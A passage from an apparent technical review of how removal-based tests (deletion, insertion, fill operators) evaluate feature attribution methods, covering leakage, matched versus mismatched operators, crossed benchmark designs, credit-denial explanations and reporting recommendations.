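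The theoretical guarantee needs a further condition, because a selector can also send information through the values it keeps. For example, suppose an irrelevant pixel is black or white at random. The selector keeps the pixel if it is white in class 1 or black in class 0, and otherwise replaces it with a random draw. The pixel's colour then matches the class 75 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, even though the replacement is completely random.

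*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a condition that rules this out. A selector has no leakage exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The paper's method meets this condition by revealing features in steps and choosing what to reveal next based only on the features already revealed.

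Ordinary attribution methods can't be expected to meet this condition, because their choice of features reveals something about the hidden ones. Even in a linear model, if the top-ranked feature contributes 3, we learn that no hidden feature contributes more than 3. This is usually harmless, so it is more useful to ask how much a selection reveals than whether it reveals anything.

### Leaving out the counter-evidence

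A selection can also mislead when the scoring model ignores the mask's shape. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) imagine a hospital note that contains "pt denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient has a 55 percent chance of readmission. If an explanation for "readmitted" leaves out "denies", which is evidence against that label, the chance may appear to be 80 percent, even though every word shown comes from the note.

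They prove that an explanation made for the true label can predict that label better than the full input does. An explanation computed from the input alone can't do this on average, because it contains no information that the input lacks. For individual inputs, though, it can still make the predicted class look too likely. This raises the insertion score for the predicted class, whether the scoring model is the original or a new one.

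Jethani and colleagues tested seven common methods, including LIME and SHAP, on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When the methods explained the true label, many scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. Part of the excess could come from error in the scoring model, which was trained on random masks. But the excess was smaller for two methods that can't leak on average, so the researchers consider leakage the main cause.

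### Leakage, adversarial masks and matched operators

Removal scores can also rise while the predictions and explanations for complete texts stay the same. In the experiment by Hsia and colleagues, comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 on movie reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ across the methods they tried.

In mask-shape leakage, the scoring model can predict the answer from which pixels were selected. An adversarial mask doesn't need to encode the answer, because it works by making a fixed model misread the image. A matched operator involves neither problem. The map may correctly describe the model's response to one fill, and it scores well because the test uses the same fill. Changing the fill can expose a matched operator or an adversarial mask, but replacing grey with another fixed colour leaves the mask's shape just as visible to a retrained model. Scoring the same masks with a model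 trained on random masks can detect that leakage.

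## How can methods be compared without the operator deciding the result?

To measure how much a method gains from using the same operator as the test, a benchmark has to vary the operator in both the methods and the tests. Most proposals for fairer removal tests instead change the score, the fill or the model. Each reduces some of the instability, but none measures that gain.

### Combining the two removal directions

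A fill that disrupts the model lowers the curve of every ranking, including a random one. Let $R$ be the random-order score, $D$ the area when the most influential features go first, and $L$ the area when the least influential go first. Blücher and colleagues measure each area by its improvement over random removal, which is $R - D$ in one direction and $L - R$ in the other. The best possible values are $R$ and $1 - R$. They then add the two improvements:

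$$(R - D) + (L - R) = L - D.$$

The symmetric relevance gain, the two-sided score from the Shapley experiment, is a sum in which the random-order score cancels. It equals the insertion score minus the deletion score if both use the same operator, and its upper limit is 1 for every fill. A random ranking gets zero on average, because a random order is still random when reversed.

The 40 versions of the removal test produced 17 different rankings in one direction and 23 in the other, but only 7 with the symmetric gain. The remaining disagreements were swaps between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the standard deviation across the 40 versions was about 0.10 in one direction and 0.11 in the other, but only 0.02 for the symmetric gain. These figures imply that the two one-sided improvements had a correlation of about −0.98.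 Versions of the test that raised one lowered the other by almost the same amount, as we would expect if most of the variation came from $R$.

Picard and colleagues tested the symmetric gain with 12 attribution methods and 10 operators, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think the earlier experiment got a different result because it lacked operators that remove a lot of information. The number of methods may also matter, since 12 methods form 66 pairs that could swap places, while the six methods and random order in the earlier experiment form only 21. Picard and colleagues plot the rankings without counting how many differ, so it is hard to tell how many changes involve methods with nearly equal scores.

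Some instability should remain, because the subtraction removes only an offset that all methods share in a given test. It doesn't remove the advantage from a matched operator, which is specific to one pairing of method and test. For example, if matching lowers a method's $D$ by 0.02 and raises its $L$ by 0.02, its symmetric gain rises by 0.04.

The linear model with three features shows this exactly. Occlusion with a zero fill gave order A, and occlusion with a mean fill gave order B:

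| | Test with zero fill | Test with mean fill |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order score | 4.5 | 6 |
| Symmetric gain of order A | **1** | −0.5 |
| Symmetric gain of order B | −0.5 | **1** |

Changing the fill raises the random-order score from 4.5 to 6. This shift doesn't affect the symmetric gain, but each order still scores best on the test that uses the operator that produced it, and worse than random on the other test.

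The same happens in every additive model whose fill for one feature doesn't depend on which others are missing. Removing the top $k$ features and removing all the others give two outputs that add up to $v(N) + v(\emptyset)$. Averaging over all $k$ gives $L + D = 2R$ for every ranking of the features. The symmetric gain is then $2(R - D)$, which ranks methods exactly as the deletion score does. It can order methods differently only when features interact.

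Features interact in image classifiers, but a matched operator still has an advantage there. In the crossed Shapley experiment, a mismatched operator lowered the symmetric gain by about five times as much as it lowered the one-sided score, although part of this difference comes from the wider range of the symmetric gain. The symmetric gain is a good remedy for fills that leave too little room for change in one direction, and it lets a tester use inpainting that needs less compute than a diffusion model, but it doesn't make a test neutral between methods with different operators.

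### Looking for a better fill

Picard and colleagues would rather improve the operator. They want a fill that removes the information in a region and keeps the altered image close to the model's training data. They measure information removal by how much the network's raw class scores shrink as fill replaces the image, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image, which they also used to criticise insertion. Among the existing fills they tested, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images.

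They also require that the network's output not favor any class when the image is made entirely of fill. Most of the fills they tried fail this requirement. Which fills meet it depends on the network, so they compute a separate fill image for each network.

They do this with feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until chosen parts of a network respond in a chosen way. Researchers normally use it to find images that excite a neuron strongly. Here the goal is an image for which the layer just before the output produces only zeros:

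$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*}).$$

The function $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image from its frequencies. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns lie. The strengths $r$ of the frequencies stay fixed at the dataset's average to keep the result closer to a natural image. If the layer does output zeros, the class scores are just the constants that the last layer adds for every image.

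The fill images for nine networks looked very different depending on the architecture, training data and augmentation. On the two measures, the new fill removed more information than the existing ones and stayed closer to the training data.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that rankings based on the new fill are more accurate. That would require an independent check, such as evidence planted in the training data. The construction also controls only the case where fill covers the whole image. Most images in a test mix fill with original pixels, and a piece of fill next to a dog's ear can still create an edge or texture that the network recognises. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. They also suggest that attribution methods which mask parts of the input could benefit from their findings about fills, but a method that adopted the new fill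 would again be using the same fill as the test.

Picard and colleagues argue that generative models may not avoid the trade-off, even though they fill the hole with something natural, because the fill depends on the rest of the image. In their husky example, the output hardly falls when a map correctly ranks the snow first, because the generative model replaces the removed snow with more snow. If a map wrongly ranks the dog first, the model may paint snow over the dog, which adds evidence for "husky". The test then cannot reward the correct map for finding the snow.

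In a second example, one map selects scattered random pixels and another selects pixels in a more structured way. A diffusion model rebuilds an image with the same content in both cases, and the two maps get identical deletion scores.

These examples don't show how often the problem occurs. The comparison with dropped patches on a vision transformer suggested that restored evidence isn't a large problem on average. But an average can hide serious failures for particular cues, and a model's reliance on backgrounds it should ignore is among the things people most want an explanation to reveal. Picard and colleagues leave open the possibility of a more reliable generative fill.

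### Changing the model or the task

Another option is to keep a simple fill and teach the model to handle it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, do this with a test that removes only one patch at a time:

1. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet photographs, replacing one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros in half of them.
2. For each test photograph, remove each of the 16 patches separately and record how far the raw score of the correct class falls.
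3. Add up the attribution scores within each patch.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums, and average it over all photographs.

Training and testing use the same mix of intact images and images with one missing patch, so the altered images are no longer out of distribution. The position of the missing patch is random during training, so the network can't learn to infer the class from it.

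Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1 to 76.9 percent. When the tester removed whichever patch hurt accuracy most, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.9 to 54.0 percent. It changed the network's probability for the target class by 0.049 on average, while two different architectures, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, differed by 0.133. The fine-tuned network therefore seems to behave much like the original, but it is still a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

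Hesse and colleagues ran integrated gradients and RISE, each with two operators. They compared their test with the same single-patch test on the original network and with a test that removes patches cumulatively in ranked order. All three tests use a zero fill, and higher scores are better. The first column uses a different scale from the other two.

| Method | Ranked removal, original network | Single patch, original network | Single patch, fine-tuned network |
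|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients, uniform noise | 0.198 | 0.261 | **0.255** |
| RISE, zero | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| RISE, uniform noise | 0.412 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
| Grad-CAM | **0.537** | **0.342** | 0.236 |

RISE does better with the matched operator in every column, while integrated gradients does better with the mismatched one. A noise reference mostly avoids the blind spot for pixels that already have the reference colour, and this may outweigh the loss from the mismatch. Fine-tuning changes which method ranks first. Grad-CAM leads in both tests on the original network but comes behind integrated gradients with noise on the fine-tuned one.

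Hesse and colleagues also repeated the procedure with other fills, fine-tuning a network for each. The zero-fill ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the random-noise ranking and 0.96 with the strong-blur ranking. Noise that averages zero is equivalent to a zero fill in a linear model, so the blur result is better evidence that the test depends little on the operator. One likely reason for this is that the fill replaces only one of the 16 patches at a time, so it has less influence on the image as a whole.

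However, the test by Hesse and colleagues compares each map with a list of occlusion scores. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would get a correlation of 1 by construction, as it does on deletion rank correlation. This guaranteed top score doesn't appear in their results because they did not include occlusion among their 23 methods. Their test depends less on the fill, but its design strongly favors one kind of attribution.

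Like occlusion, the test misses redundant evidence. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that every explanation simplifies the model and that no single simplification is correct. That is true, but the choice of simplification then decides which methods do well and affects which models do well. BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image by combining evidence from small local regions, scored 0.797, while the best method on ResNet-50 scored 0.255. When regions contribute almost independently, single-patch removal describes the model well, and maps can easily match its results.

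Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, also train networks on altered images, darkening or blurring regions as common removal tests do. They wanted to make the rankings of attribution methods more consistent across photographs, and they report significant improvements that depend on the test, the dataset and the methods. This makes a benchmark more repeatable but doesn't rule out bias. Their training masks also follow the network's activations, unlike the random patches that Hesse and colleagues use, so the network could learn about the class from the shape of the mask.

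Cai and colleagues remove many features at once and retrain, but try to stay closer to the original model. They keep only the top-ranked features and fine-tune just the network's last layer. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run the opposite test, which removes the features with the largest scores regardless of sign, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area means the map separates relevant from irrelevant features better.

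In Cai and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients had the largest area on all three small datasets. They take this as a sign that the test works, because they expect, on theoretical grounds, that a method with an explicit baseline will win. But in these experiments the test replaces removed features with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses. The two competitors, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, have no removal operator, so integrated gradients may owe part of its lead to sharing a baseline with the test.

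Sharing a removal operator with the test does not always give a method a higher score, though. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50 while SmoothGrad scored 9.6, but on a Swin transformer integrated gradients scored only 3.3 and SmoothGrad scored 14.4. The best method on both networks was a version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy inputs, which scored about 30 on each. Separating the quality of these methods from the effect of the shared operator would require repeating the test with other baselines.

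### A crossed design

Blücher et al. and Schut et al. have already combined different removal operators for producing maps with different operators for testing them, but only for one or two attribution methods. Their results suggest doing the same for a whole benchmark, though this is an inference, not an established protocol.

The tester chooses a set of operators, computes every removal-based method with each of them, and scores every resulting map on every test. Methods without an operator, such as Grad-CAM, need only one map per image. Let $s_m(a, t)$ be the score of method $m$ when it uses operator $a$ and the test uses operator $t$. With $K$ operators, the matched and mismatched averages are

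$$M_m = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t} s_m(t, t), \qquad U_m = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{a \neq t} s_m(a, t).$$

If higher scores are better, $M_m - U_m$ is the method's gain from matching. As in the crossed Shapley experiment, a fill that is good in general can't produce this gain.

For example, suppose a removal-based method averages 0.50 in the matched cells and 0.42 in the mismatched ones, while a gradient-based method, which uses no operator, averages 0.45 over all the tests. A benchmark that used the first method's operator would probably rank that method first. The crossed table would show that it leads only when the map and the test use the same operator.

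The two averages aren't enough, because they depend on which operators the tester includes. Opposite colours such as black and white make removal-based methods look worse, while several similar fills make the mismatched cells almost matched. The tester should therefore publish the whole table. Error bars would also help, since some differences between operators are only about 0.001.

The mismatched average may also be too pessimistic, because in practice someone would use a method with its best operator instead of a randomly chosen one. The tester could select each method's operator using some of the tests and then report the method's score on a test with a different operator, much as one tunes a classifier on one set of data and evaluates it on another. The same rule would work for metric-optimized explanations. Ra-NEM, for example, was trained with all three fills used in its tests, so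 it would need to be tested with a fourth. The diffusion benchmark by Blücher and colleagues comes close to this arrangement, because no method in it used the diffusion model.

A method could still share the test's patch size or remove features in similarly large groups. Crossing five fills with four patch sizes would give 20 operators and 400 cells per method, which is rarely practical, so it makes sense to vary the fill first. Even with only five fills, each removal-based method needs five maps and 25 test scores per image.

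An alternative that takes less work, close to what Schut and colleagues propose, is to let every method use the test's removal operator. But Grad-CAM has no operator to adapt, and the other methods don't benefit equally. MMBS, for example, gained nearly twice as much from matching as integrated gradients did.

### When matching is the right choice

Sometimes a test should use the method's own operator. Suppose a camera sometimes transmits grey blocks in place of parts of its picture, and an engineer wants to know which missing parts would most affect the classifier's output. A map computed with a grey fill is meant to show this, and a test with a grey fill checks directly whether it does. A test with blurred patches would measure the effect of blurring, which the map isn't meant to show and the engineer doesn't need to know.

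Shanklin and colleagues argue that testing whether an explanation is faithful requires a specific claim to test, and that a list of attribution scores doesn't specify one. One could read the same scores as predictions of how much the output changes when each feature changes, or only as a ranking of the features. A tester therefore has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original (the removal operator is part of this decision), what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results.

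Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that computes Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant and lists the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues ask which reference applicant the procedure should use, and give three kinds of reasons for choosing one close to the approval threshold:

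- The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it.
- The official interpretation of the rules gives, as one acceptable method, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.
- The notice should help applicants see where they fell short.

The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but they illustrate it with a more generally favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

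The choice of comparison matters for testing because it can change which feature ranks first. In a made-up example, a lender's risk score adds 2 points for each late payment and 1 point for every 10 percent of the credit limit in use. The lender refuses an applicant who has three late payments and uses 90 percent of the limit. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with two late payments and 50 percent in use, the applicant has 2 extra points from late payments and 4 from credit use, so credit use is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with an excellent customer, with no late payments and 40 percent in use, the applicant has 6 extra points from late payments and 5 from credit use, so late payments are the main reason.

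If the notice should explain why the applicant missed the threshold, both the explanation and the test should use the first comparison. A test that replaced the applicant's values with those of the excellent customer would wrongly penalise the notice for naming credit use first.

An attribution method and a test can disagree about interactions even when both use the right reference. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. A notice naming those two factors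 would therefore do better on a test that changes one factor at a time. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that such a test is always right, because it fails when either of two problems alone is enough to cause the full penalty.

A good score on a matched test, which uses the same operator that produced the map, shows only that the map describes the model's response to that operator. This is too narrow to support a claim that a classifier recognised a dog by its ears. Hiding the ears should matter whether the fill is grey, blurred or a patch from another photograph, so mismatched tests, which use other operators, are directly relevant to that claim.

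Cai and colleagues' argument for testing a method with its own baseline is strongest when we check only that method's claim. When methods have different baselines, no single test can use the right one for all of them. A benchmark could check each method against its own claim, but the scores would measure different things and wouldn't form a meaningful ranking.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which should be stated with any heatmap. They group these assumptions into five choices and turn them into a checklist for studies that use attributions: what the model's output means when features are absent, which reference the method compares the input with, which path leads from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back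 through a network's layers. Shanklin and colleagues would also have studies justify each choice, so that readers can judge whether it suits the explanation's purpose.

The checklist is for attributions, but most of the same choices arise in removal tests. The evidence on operators suggests reporting at least these details of a test:

- the actual fill values after preprocessing, and the size and shape of the removed patches
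- the removal order, and whether the test records probabilities, their logarithms or raw class scores
- the random-order score, which shows how much room the test leaves for improvement
- the operator of every method in the comparison, with matched results marked
- any operators that the researchers tried and left out.

The last item makes it harder to pick a test that favours a particular method. The actual fill values matter because fills with different names can be identical. For example, on images centred on the training average, integrated gradients with a "zero" reference and a deletion test with a "mean colour" fill use the same colour.
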